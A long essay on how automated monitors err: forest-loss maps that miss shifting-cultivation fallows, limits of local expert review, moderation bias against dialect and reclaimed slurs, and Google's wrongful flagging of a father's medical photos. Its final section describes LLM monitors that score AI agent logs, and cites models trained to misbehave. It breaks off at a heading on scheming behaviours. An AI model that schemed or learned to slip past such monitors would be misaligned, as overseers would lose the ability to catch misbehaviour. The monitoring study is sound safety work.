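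Regional totals can hide even more. Mongabay India reports that wildfires caused 65.4% of the loss in "Asia", but that region excludes Southeast Asia, and most of its wildfire loss was in Russia. Shifting cultivation accounts for only 1.5% of the Asian total but about 60% of India's loss, according to figures in Northeast Now.

Developers can make later revisions easier by keeping more detail than the current categories need. The newer map includes the probability of each cause in each cell, so a user can set aside cells where no cause exceeds, say, 60%. The labelled plots also have tags, including one for the management of existing tree crops. The team could use that tag to start separating replanted oil palms from new plantations without labelling every plot again. But the files don't record the length of a fallow, so analysts would have to inspect the farm plots again to draw the line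 between shifting cultivation and permanent agriculture at four years.

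## What local expert review adds and where it stops

To distinguish fallows from permanent farms more accurately, mapmakers need people who can tell the two apart. Many therefore call for local expert review, in which people with first-hand knowledge of a place or practice check a monitor's work. These experts can help write the list of categories, label the examples that train and test the classifier, or check individual flags.

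When a review form lacks a category that reviewers need, only changing its list of answers can fix the problem. Suppose a farmer from Mizoram reviews flags on a form that offers two answers, "forest loss confirmed" and "no forest loss". One flag shows a ten-year fallow that a neighbour has just recut. The farmer knows this, but the form has no place to record it. "Forest loss confirmed" is accurate, since the trees are gone, but officials will read it as deforestation. The farmer could protect the neighbour by choosing "no forest loss", but that answer would be false.

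Well-equipped experts can face the same problem. For *A national-scale land cover reference dataset from local crowdsourcing initiatives in Indonesia* (2022), Yowargana, Zulkarnain and colleagues had mapping specialists from government agencies, universities and civil society groups across Indonesia label satellite images of plots 100 metres on a side. The specialists could consult Landsat records going back to 1984. They chose from 17 classes, including agroforestry, shrub, cropland, cleared land and six kinds of natural forest, but none for shifting cultivation or fallow. A specialist from Borneo who recognises a seven-year fallow has to label it shrub, logged-over forest or something else on the list. If colleagues choose the same label, the dataset records a consensus on that label.

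Local experts helped design those 17 classes for a national assessment of land restoration. The choice of classes depends on what the map is for, so involving local experts doesn't guarantee a class for every local practice.

An "other" label helps only if it is specific. *Alert-Driven Community-Based Forest Monitoring* (Cappello, Pratihast and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a Peruvian government programme in which communities check satellite alerts. Its categories for the information in the communities' records include "other", for entries that "could either not be identified or did not fit under another category". An illegible note and a clear description of an unlisted practice would both get this label.

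### Seven months in the Garo Hills

The 2019 map of West Garo Hills is close to a best case, because local knowledge shaped both its categories and its examples. Amit John Kurien, the lead author, stayed in the district from November 2013 to May 2014, gathered data in more than 16 villages and walked the land with residents who could explain the stages of the rotation. Kurien and colleagues compiled 677 patches of known land use, each at least three Landsat pixels wide, with some added from high-resolution images. They used 367 to train the classifier and 310 to test it.

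The fieldwork showed them how many different things "active field" could mean in a satellite image. They trained the classifier separately on first-year plots that farmers had only cleared, first-year plots that they had also burned, and second-year plots, and then merged the three into one class. The results for the whole rotation were uneven:

| Class | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
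| Active shifting cultivation | 91% | 89% |
| Young fallow | 52% | 35% |
| Old fallow | 33% | 89% |
| Old-growth forest | 66% | 58% |

(These figures come from the error table in the paper, whose text swaps the two for old-growth forest.)

The map labelled 251 of the 720 test pixels of young fallow correctly and another 251 as active fields. It also labelled 158 pixels of old-growth forest as old fallow, more than the 138 pixels of old fallow it labelled correctly. Kurien and colleagues explain that farmers plant trees in their fallows, which makes the fallows look like older forest, and that people cut bamboo and timber in the old forest, which opens gaps and makes it look like fallow. Residents can tell the team which areas are fallow and which are old forest, but the two still reflect light in similar ways.

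The team bought and tested sharper Indian satellite images, with 5.8-metre pixels, but chose Landsat's 30-metre images because Landsat measures more bands of light. Images from a single farming year would have reduced the confusion over young fallows, but clouds hid the district in the seasons the team needed.

The 91% for active fields is probably too generous. User's accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test, and the team collected its patches where it travelled rather than at random. Active fields make up 56% of the test pixels but only 18% of the mapped district. In the test, the map labelled 35% of young fallow as active fields. If it does so everywhere, and if the mapped areas of 612 square kilometres of active fields and 483 of young fallow are roughly right, then:

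active fields correctly labelled = 0.89 × 612 ≈ 546 km²

young fallow labelled as active fields = 0.35 × 483 ≈ 168 km²

user's accuracy = 546 / (546 + 168) ≈ 76%

Other confusions would lower it a little further.

The team also discarded any patch whose reflectance was more than two standard deviations from its class average. This removes recording mistakes, but it can also remove unusual-looking plots that a resident had identified correctly. Those plots are the most likely to confuse the classifier or to reveal a practice that fits no class.

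Local knowledge therefore made it possible to map shifting cultivation. More computing would not have achieved this with the official categories. But the map is poor evidence about a single plot. An official who visited places labelled as old fallow might find old fallow at only one in three.

### Farmers and foresters in Rajasthan

Kurien and colleagues learned about the land from villagers, but a state forester who has worked in the same hills for twenty years is also a local expert. Robbins, in *Fixed categories in a portable landscape* (2001), compared the two kinds of expert around the Kumbhalgarh Wildlife Sanctuary in Rajasthan, a dry region of India. Robbins showed photographs of 27 sites to 68 farmers and herders and nine foresters, and asked what kind of land each site was. The foresters used seven categories, while the farmers and herders used 19 between them, several of which distinguished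 how long a field had rested or how it had become degraded.

Robbins then classified the same satellite image twice, once with the name that most local people had given each site and once with the foresters' name. To compare the two maps, Robbins grouped the names into four broad classes and calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

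| Class | Area by local names | Area by foresters' names | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivated land | 111 km² | 103 km² | 0.97 |
| Fallow and grazing land | 132 km² | 101 km² | 0.86 |
| Bare, degraded or built-up land | 91 km² | 35 km² | 0.63 |
| Forest | 329 km² | 444 km² | 0.34 |

The two groups agreed almost perfectly on which land was fields but poorly on which was forest. Much of the disputed land was covered in Mexican mesquite, an imported tree that had spread over the plains since the mid-1980s. Foresters counted it as forest. Herders got little fodder and poor firewood from it, and many saw its spread as degradation. An elder named Pema Ram Divasi told Robbins, "That is not a true forest," and listed the trees that a forest should have.

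The disagreement may be smaller than the kappa suggests. Of the land the foresters classified as forest, 181 square kilometres was not forest on the map based on local people's categories, but the software left 82 of those unclassified because the pixels didn't closely match any of the sites. Robbins points out that some people had no name for mesquite scrub, so the unclassified areas may be meaningful, but they could also result from having only 27 sites. The foresters' forest that was assigned to a different category on the local map comes to 98 square kilometres, or 22% of the foresters' total.

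Both groups were right about what was growing there, but the foresters' label is useful for finding trees and the herders' for finding grazing land. Adding more reviewers wouldn't settle the disagreement, and a majority vote would favour whichever group sent more people. Robbins's method had this weakness because it used the most common local name, which hid differences between farmers and herders. Recording both labels and who gave them at least lets the map's users see the dispute.

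### How often interpreters agree

People also disagree when they have the same training and written definitions. Pengra, Stehman and colleagues measured this in a national mapping programme in the United States (*Quality control and assessment of interpreter consistency of annual land cover reference data*, 2019). Interpreters used Landsat records and aerial photographs to label individual pixels for every year from 1984 to 2016. For 2,952 randomly chosen pixels, another interpreter independently repeated the labelling of each pixel.

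The pairs of interpreters chose the same label for a given year 88% of the time. Agreement was 94% for water and 90% for tree cover, but only 46% for "disturbed" land, which includes events such as logging and fire. Pengra and colleagues also cite an earlier test in Rondônia in the Brazilian Amazon, where pairs of interpreters agreed on 92% of primary forest but only 49% of second-growth forest. Fresh clearings and regrowth are the two stages that a reviewer of shifting cultivation most needs to recognise.

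If two interpreters give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 12% means that at least 6% of their labels are wrong. The true error rate can be much higher, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

For *Assessing interpreter's disagreements in land cover reference data collection* (2024), Reis, de Barros and colleagues had sets of three interpreters label land near the lower Tapajós river in Brazil. With ten classes, all three agreed on 39.6% of the pixels in each year, and all three gave different answers on 14.8%. With five classes, the figures were 68.8% and 2.7%. Secondary vegetation and small-scale agriculture were among the most difficult classes. A project manager could therefore raise agreement by merging the difficult classes, but that would remove the distinction between fallow and forest that local experts are supposed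 to supply.

There is less evidence on whether local interpreters do better than outsiders. *Crowdsourcing*, a study of volunteers who label satellite images on the Geo-Wiki website, cites findings that experts are more accurate than non-experts and that expertise matters more on some continents than on others. It adds that few researchers have examined how language and culture affect these labels.

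*Uncovering Shifting Cultivation Dynamics in the Amazon* (Reis, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) compares residents' memories more directly with the satellite record, using 88 plots of regrowing forest near three Brazilian rivers. The researchers asked landowners how old each forest was and how many times people had planted cassava there, then repeated the questions in different forms and to different relatives. The satellite estimate of the forest's age was within three years of the family's answer for 93% of the plots, but its count of farming cycles was within one cycle for only 55%.

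Families reported an average of 3.8 cycles, while the satellite record showed 3.0. Families counted from the first felling of the old forest, but the images begin in 1984, so the families' count may be better on some plots. Their memories can also fail, so neither source is a perfect standard. The satellite-based ages are also not entirely independent of field information, because the image record for the 20 Tapajós plots stopped in 2020 and the team used field information to extend it to 2024.

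Together the two sources show much more than a standard map does. According to the same study, Brazil's two main national land cover maps don't show shifting cultivation at all. But the families had no obvious reason to distort their answers. They might have one if an importer asked the same questions to decide whether to buy their crop.

### Community patrols in the Peruvian Amazon

A randomised trial in Peru's Loreto region tested what happens when local people receive satellite alerts and go to look. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes the trial, which included 76 Indigenous communities. The organisers drew lots in public to assign 39 communities to the programme and 37 to a comparison group.

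Each community in the programme chose three monitors, who received training, a smartphone mapping app and monthly alerts based on Landsat data. The programme paid them to patrol once a month and investigate. The community then decided whether to confront whoever was clearing the forest, call the authorities or do nothing. The table shows the estimated effect on tree cover loss per community.

| Period and group | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
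|---|---|---|
| First year, all communities | −8.4 ha | −19.4 to +2.6 ha |
| First year, higher-risk half | −22.0 ha | −46.3 to +2.3 ha |
| Second year, all communities | −3.3 ha | −13.6 to +7.0 ha |

Rainforest Foundation US, which designed and ran the programme, announced a 52% drop in deforestation in the first year. That is the central estimate, but every interval in the table includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The evidence of an effect is stronger when Slough and colleagues pool their results with those of five similar trials elsewhere, which gives an effect smaller than the Peruvian estimate but very unlikely to be due to chance.

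The number of reports per month also doubled over the first year although the monitors didn't walk any farther, which suggests that they had learned where to look for clearings. The trial can't show how much the alerts contributed, because every community in the programme received alerts, training and pay together.

The study by Slough and colleagues also did not test whether the alerts were labelled correctly. It measured success by tree cover loss in the same kind of satellite data that produced the alerts. If a patrol follows an alert, finds a family recutting its own fallow and rightly leaves them alone, the clearing still counts as loss in the results. The programme would appear to have worked if the patrol instead talked the family out of farming.

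This may not have happened often, since outsiders did most of the clearing in these communities. Slough and colleagues argue that the recorded loss was almost certainly native forest, because the region has hardly any tree plantations. But fallows also consist of native trees, so clearing one could still have been recorded as forest loss. The monitors filed 8,107 reports, and a count of how many alerts turned out to be fallows would be more useful for correcting the labels than the trial's main result.

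### Reviewers with a stake, and missing records

The places that most need local checks may be the ones where nobody can or will do them. Community leaders told the researchers that outsiders often cleared land under private deals with individual members or families, who hid the deals from everyone else. A monitor from such a family has a reason to ignore a clearing. One of the 39 communities, which was heavily invested in timber, didn't want to take part, and two others were so close to illegal activity that staff couldn't reach them safely.

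Officials have stakes too. The forestry service in Rajasthan judged its staff partly by how many trees survived, and mesquite is very hard to kill. "You cannot be promoted if the trees do not survive," one forester told Robbins. The foresters therefore had little reason to question whether mesquite scrub was "forest", though this doesn't prove they called it that to advance their careers.

People who know a place well usually want something from it, so excluding everyone with an interest would exclude most of the expertise. It is more practical to separately question people whose interests conflict, such as a forester and a herder, and to compare their answers with the plot's image history where possible.

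Reviewers sometimes have nothing to compare the answers with. The village is the natural unit for calculating fallow length in the Garo Hills, because each village rotates its fields within its traditional boundaries. No official map shows those boundaries, so Kurien and colleagues had to average over blocks of several hundred villages each. A resident could point out the boundary on foot, but a reviewer in an office couldn't use that knowledge until someone recorded it.

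Errors can also enter records when people fill in forms and each time the data changes hands. Cappello and colleagues advise Peru's forest programme to avoid ambiguous entries by replacing paper forms with mobile ones, and to reduce the handling of data between communities, their patrol committees and the government.

### Accepting the label on the screen

A reviewer who sees the monitor's label first may approve it without checking it carefully. Indirect evidence comes from a phone app that the Indonesian project ran for university students alongside the expert workshops. The app showed students an image with a label from an existing map and asked, for example, whether they saw undisturbed forest in more than half of the picture. Students swiped to answer yes, no or not sure.

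In about four and a half months, 335 people submitted more than two million answers. Yowargana and colleagues report that answers took 2.4 seconds on average and half took a second or less. The ten most active people supplied about 60% of the total.

That pace leaves little time to question a label, but it doesn't prove that the students simply accepted the labels. Some images are easy to judge at a glance, and the app gave people a reason to hurry by rewarding quantity as well as quality, with paid internships for the top three scorers. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to show comparable reviewers the same images and randomly choose who sees a label.

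As a safeguard, the app mixed in control images that an expert had already labelled, and students gained or lost points depending on their answers. On average, 29% of the images in each set were controls. An agency could similarly plant flags that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

In the earlier example of an importer's screen, 495 of the 585 flags were wrong. If reviewers reject only a fifth of the planted errors, and treat real errors the same way, they would clear 99 of the wrongly flagged farmers and confirm the other 396. The review would leave those 396 worse off, because their flags would now carry a human reviewer's approval.

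### Ten thousand flags

Pengra and colleagues gave each interpreter 100 to 200 pixels for about 60 hours of work, or 18 to 36 minutes per pixel, so 20 minutes is a reasonable allowance for reading one plot's history on a screen. The visit time in the next table is an assumption.

| Method | Time per flag | Time for 10,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a label in an app | 2.4 seconds | 7 hours |
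| Reading the plot's image history | 20 minutes | 3,333 hours |
| Visiting the plot and asking the farmer | 4 hours | 40,000 hours |

One person working 1,700 hours a year would need about two years to read the histories and more than 23 to make the visits. Reviewers using the app could get through the flags in a day, but at that speed they can do little more than approve the labels.

Defenders of automated screening reply that nobody needs to check every flag, because reviewers can examine a random sample and people who think a flag is wrong can appeal. Pengra and colleagues similarly considered it impractical for experts to review every label in their data, so they used the pixels with two interpretations to measure consistency and to choose cases for senior staff.

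The importer's screen is a way to test this reply. At the same error rates, about 8,460 of 10,000 flags would be wrong, and about 6,920 of those would be on recut fallows. A random sample of 400 flags would take 133 hours to review and would contain about 338 wrong flags, 277 of them on fallows. It would estimate the overall share of wrong flags to within about 3.5 percentage points.

If the importer then corrects only the flags in the sample, more than 8,100 wrong ones remain. If the reviewers recognise the fallows and the importer changes the rule so that the screen wrongly flags 1% of lawful fallows instead of 45%, about 6,770 wrong flags disappear without anyone checking them individually. Sampling works this well only because most of the errors have one cause and the reviewers have a way to report it. If the form offered only "confirmed" and "rejected", the importer would learn from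 the sample that the screen was bad, but not why.

Scattered errors are harder to fix. In the American programme, interpreters received regular feedback on where they differed from their colleagues. Agreement on disturbed land rose from 34% in the first batch of pixels to around 50% in later batches, but this rise could be due to chance. Most other classes showed little or no trend, even though the programme knew in detail how often interpreters disagreed on them.

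Appeals can correct individual cases that a sample misses, but only if farmers make them, and there is little direct evidence on how many would. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged farmers appealed, reviewers would spend about 280 hours on 846 cases, and some 7,600 wrong flags would stand. A farmer first has to learn about the flag, and a buyer who quietly changes suppliers may never mention it. The farmer then needs evidence, which the satellite record often can't supply for a long fallow. Appeals also can't uncover violations that the screen missed.

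Even a small number of appeals can reveal a missing category if the form prompts farmers to give a reason in their own words. Hundreds of farmers writing "this is my fallow" would point to the same fault as the random sample. Reviewing the sample and the appeals together would take about 415 hours, an eighth of the time needed to read every plot's history. But most of the wrongly flagged farmers would benefit only if the importer changed the rule before dropping them as suppliers.

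## Monitors of human speech and images

Content moderation, in which platforms enforce their rules about what people may post or store, is a good place to check whether the kinds of errors found in forest maps also occur elsewhere, because its errors are easier to detect. People usually notice when a post disappears or an account stops working, and they can complain, whereas a farmer may never learn that an importer's screening flagged a plot. Researchers can also test moderation software by feeding it sentences.

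A moderation system always has a correct label for harmless material, such as "none" or "safe", whereas a forest map without a fallow class has no correct label for fallow land. The system can still mislabel harmless material that looks like a violation if the facts that set it apart are not in the text or image.

### Dialect and toxicity

African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans use in speech and online. Some of its everyday phrases contain words that other people find rude. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested a few of these phrases on Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores a text's toxicity, meaning roughly how rude or hostile it is. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, a score of 95%.

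To see how such a bias could arise, Sap and colleagues examined two Twitter datasets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Paid online workers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one dataset as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35).

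They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on African American English with those on "white-aligned" English, the vocabulary typical of white users.

| Result on test tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset, overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second dataset, wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
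| Second dataset, overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, even though it wrongly called them offensive five times as often. This is possible because the annotators had labelled at least 88% of these tweets offensive. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets without that label but made errors on only 5.7% of the total, so at most 5.7 / 46.3, or 12%, can have lacked the label. These were not typical tweets, since the dataset's creators had searched for words from a list of hate speech terms. But as with the forest maps, the test can't reveal mistakes that the classifier shares with the annotators.

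On a broader collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. Among users who had stated their race, African Americans' tweets were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive. These differences measure bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues assumed. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

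### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested a correction. They gave 1,351 tweets to three groups of annotators and collected five answers per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the researchers asked the third to consider the author's likely race. The table shows whether each group thought a tweet in African American English could offend anyone.

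| What annotators had | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| The tweet and a prompt about race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

Giving annotators context before they labelled the tweets therefore changed their labels. It had less effect on whether annotators were offended themselves, where only the prompt about race made a statistically significant difference. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment measured how much the labels changed, not whether they became more accurate. A tweet can be in dialect and still be abusive, and annotators who rated every dialect tweet more leniently would produce the same averages.

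Toxicity ratings also depend on who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black statements as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black statements were closer to these annotators' ratings than to those of other annotators.

### Does the gap persist with language models?

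Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used classifier of the older kind still scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

Large language models are trained on far more dialect, and the newer ones tested seem more consistent. For *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite 3,000 sentences in five dialects and checked whether four models still gave each sentence the same hate speech label. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its label for 20% of the African American English versions, and GPT-4-turbo for 8.5%. But GPT-4-turbo also changed its label for 10.5% of the British versions, so a changed label isn't in itself evidence of bias against one group. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" in African American or Jamaican dialect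 than in the others.

A weakness of this test is that the dialect versions are machine-made, and the conversion can change the meaning. In one published example, a wish to shoot children became, in the British version, a suggestion that a "bashing" would sort them out. A model that labels the two versions differently may be responding to the change in content rather than the dialect.

Bias can also enter during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers while it is learning. The reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for African American English than for mainstream English, and they often gave African American English lower scores.

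As Perspective is phased out, platforms are turning to language models that are given the rules as written instructions. In principle, platforms can then add a missing distinction by editing a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of examples. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with reclaimed slurs, insults that the people they target have adopted as expressions of pride or friendship. They gave eight systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and compared the answers with the majority view of annotators from the community concerned.

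Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, only one system did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04. WildGuard, a tool designed mainly to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved four systems and made two worse. The other two had no prompt that could be changed in this way. Google's ShieldGemma gained most on the F1 score, which combines user's and producer's accuracy for the label "reclaimed":

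F1 = 2 × user's accuracy × producer's accuracy / (user's accuracy + producer's accuracy)

ShieldGemma's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have a user's accuracy of 59%, a producer's accuracy of 100% and an F1 of 0.74. A system's score can therefore rise without the system getting better at telling the two uses apart. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests some real improvement, but ShieldGemma also missed more abuse.

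The low agreement between the systems and the annotators also makes the systems look worse than they are. The annotators answered assuming that the post's author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt contained only the post and the slur. The annotators also disagreed with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, so no system could agree closely with all of the annotators.

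Commercial moderation services make similar mistakes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five services. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hate speech, but missed hate without slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors come from judging a message by its wording instead of by what it does. If so, making a system less sensitive would spare dialect speakers some wrong flags but leave them less protected from abuse. Two of the three work for a company that sells safety software, and the paper's tests compare languages, not dialects.

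Language models therefore still misread some of what people say within their own communities, but the size of the dialect gap in current systems is uncertain. Malik and colleagues used artificial dialect, Chance and Chang tested three slurs, and newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

### Photographs for a doctor

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from a message or photograph alone whether it is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise.

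The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers.

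Google searches for child sexual abuse images in two ways. It compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which would not have matched a new family photograph. It also uses a classifier, developed in 2018, to find images that nobody has reported before. Google trained the classifier on suspected abuse images from users' accounts. The training set included harmless images so that the classifier would not flag babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers. The article does not mention medical photographs among the harmless examples.

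The classifier flagged Mark's pictures, and under Google's procedure a human reviewer then had to confirm that they met the legal definition of abuse material. Google had consulted paediatricians to help its reviewers recognise medical conditions, but its head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. They were looking for the medical purpose in the picture, but the better evidence was the family's exchange with the clinic, by phone and through the clinic's own messaging system.

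Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his phone number and more than a decade of photographs. Google also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. San Francisco police obtained everything in his Google account, and the investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Google had already rejected an appeal in which Mark explained the infection. He appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

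A father in Houston had the same experience that weekend. Police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

Mark's case involved more than a misread medical photograph. Google's staff searched the rest of his account and found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they also judged to be a problem. Mark didn't remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. The police had the same material and found no crime. The digital rights group EFF objects that Google searched his entire collection of family photographs.

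The false labels also entered the statistics. The clearing house said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. That total included both boys, much as a deforestation total can include a recut fallow. The clearing house received about 80,000 reports a day and had 40 analysts, who gave priority to images they had not seen before, so a misjudged family photograph is among the first they review.

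### Why platforms flag on slight suspicion

That priority makes sense because a new image may show a child who is still being abused. The European Commission concluded that voluntary scanning by companies helps identify and rescue victims. When the EU privacy exemption that allowed such scanning expired, Google's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* warned that children would be less protected. A resolution the European Parliament adopted in July, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), concerns a new exemption.

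The argument for a strict threshold can be written as a comparison of expected harms. If p is the probability that an image shows abuse, flagging it does less harm than ignoring it when:

p × harm of a missed case > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong flag

If missing a case is 99 times as harmful as a wrong flag, the platform should flag any image with more than a 1% chance of being a case. This policy could be right even though most flags near that threshold would be wrong.

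This is a strong argument for having someone look at the image. Reporting a parent to the authorities does far more harm than looking does if the suspicion is wrong, so it requires a higher probability. Permanently closing an account is a separate decision. By the time Google rejected Mark's second appeal, the police had examined the evidence and found no crime, so the probability that justified the first look was out of date.

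Dave Willner, who used to work in trust and safety at several technology companies, partly defends Google in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He points out that abusers collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. That is a reason to remove a picture even when its owner has done nothing wrong, but it doesn't explain why the owner should also lose ten years of email.

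### What changed in the appeals process

Two months after the article about Mark, Google vice-president Jasper (2022) promised in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that users would get more detailed reasons for a suspension and could submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Google's current help page also lists milder penalties, including a warning. Google allows two appeals, the second with new information, and closes any after that.

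The NZ Herald article reports that, about a year after that promise, Google locked an Australian mother, Jennifer Watkins, out of her account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bare bottom on a dare. Google told her the reason, which was an improvement, but rejected her appeals for more than a month. It restored her account a day after a reporter asked about it.

The reviewers had context in this case. Watkins had explained in her appeal that her seven-year-old sons thought "butts are funny" and had uploaded the video, and Google's agents replied that it broke the rules even if the child hadn't understood what he was doing. The label was coarse, like "tree cover loss", and the same penalty applied to a prank and to exploitation. Such cases may be common. Facebook's data scientists examined a small sample of users flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children and found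 that more than 75% showed no malicious intent. Some were teenagers in a relationship who had shared pictures of themselves.

A correct label for an image can also lead to a wrong conclusion about its owner. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that an app developer lost access to his Google accounts for months after uploading a widely used research dataset that, without his knowledge, contained real abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation.

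Google's error rate on such decisions is hard to establish. Jasper calls the false positive rate "incredibly low" without giving a figure, and neither her post nor the help page gives the number of successful appeals. Google suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022, so even a 1% error rate would mean about 2,700 accounts were wrongly suspended.

An average error rate could also hide errors concentrated in one group of images. About 90% of the imagery that Google reports matches known abuse images, and the other 10% is newly discovered. Suppose one in 1,000 images is reported by mistake, and all the mistakes are among the newly discovered images. The error rate for that group would then be one in 100, ten times the average.

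European data may not fill the gap. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer quotes the Commission as conceding in its 2025 evaluation that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Breyer campaigns against the scanning, but its defenders also lack the figures to show that wrong accusations are rare.

### Context and the power to use it

The tweet experiment and the photograph cases both depended on facts missing from the original record. People responded to those facts in different ways.

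| Who judged | What they had besides the tweet or photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the tweet experiment | The likely dialect | Fewer "offensive" labels |
| Google's first reviewer | No record of the clinic's request | Flag confirmed |
| Google's appeal staff | Mark's explanation, then the police report | Account stayed closed |
| San Francisco police | Everything in Mark's Google account | No crime found |
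| Houston police | The father's messages with the paediatrician | Father cleared |

Timing may explain the difference. The annotators learned the dialect before they chose a label, while Google's appeal staff received a father's explanation after the company had closed his account, and reviewers often defer to an existing label. But the police also got the facts late, and they cleared both fathers. The police had to decide whether a crime had occurred, whereas Google was deciding whether to keep a customer. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, told The New York Times she suspected that refusing service was easier for Google than working out which pictures of children are appropriate.

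An outside appeals body would not have that incentive, but it might lack the facts. Courthouse News reports that YouTube withholds user data from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles moderation disputes, because YouTube considers the centre's privacy safeguards inadequate.

### Where the comparison with land is weak

Collecting context intrudes more on people than on land. Thirty years of satellite images can show when someone cleared a hillside, but collecting ten years of a person's photographs and messages would expose most of their private life. Mark's case shows the risk, because the search for more evidence led to a second accusation. Moderators who wanted to know whether the person who wrote a slur belonged to the group it targets would have to ask for, or guess, that person's race or sexuality. The information might not help even then. When Malik and colleagues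 added the words "The African-American person said" before a sentence, the smallest model they tested changed 24% of its labels.

People can also change how they write. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removals led disabled users to censor themselves or leave a platform. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 20% of the 1,000 harmless posts that people write in a dialect each day. If people write half of those posts in standard English instead, wrong removals fall from 200 to 100 although the software is no better. Farmers can also adapt to a rule, for instance by recutting fallows early. A satellite can record that clearing, but a platform has no record of the posts people decide not to write.

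The correct label is also harder to establish for speech. A good series of images can settle whether someone cleared a plot in 2012, even if foresters and herders disagree about what to call the trees there now. More evidence about a post may not settle whether a slur in it is acceptable, because members of the same community disagree. Chance and colleagues interviewed annotators, who traced some of their disagreements to their own experiences with the words. A platform that asks community members to review posts should therefore keep their individual answers.

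## Monitors that watch AI agents

An AI agent's explanation of what it meant to do is much less reliable than the one a moderator can get from the person who wrote a post. An agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, for example by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Each step leaves an entry in a log. Agents can fill logs much faster than people can read them, so developers have another language model read them first.

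This monitoring model receives the log of a job along with a written policy or a list of misbehaviours. It compares the two and returns a label and a score. If the score reaches the developer's chosen threshold, the job is flagged, and a person reads the log and decides what to do.

A monitor's results depend heavily on the choice of model and threshold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The answers came from language models that extra training had made more likely to misbehave. The share labelled "misaligned" ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, and the whole difference came from the monitoring.

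### A list of scheming behaviours

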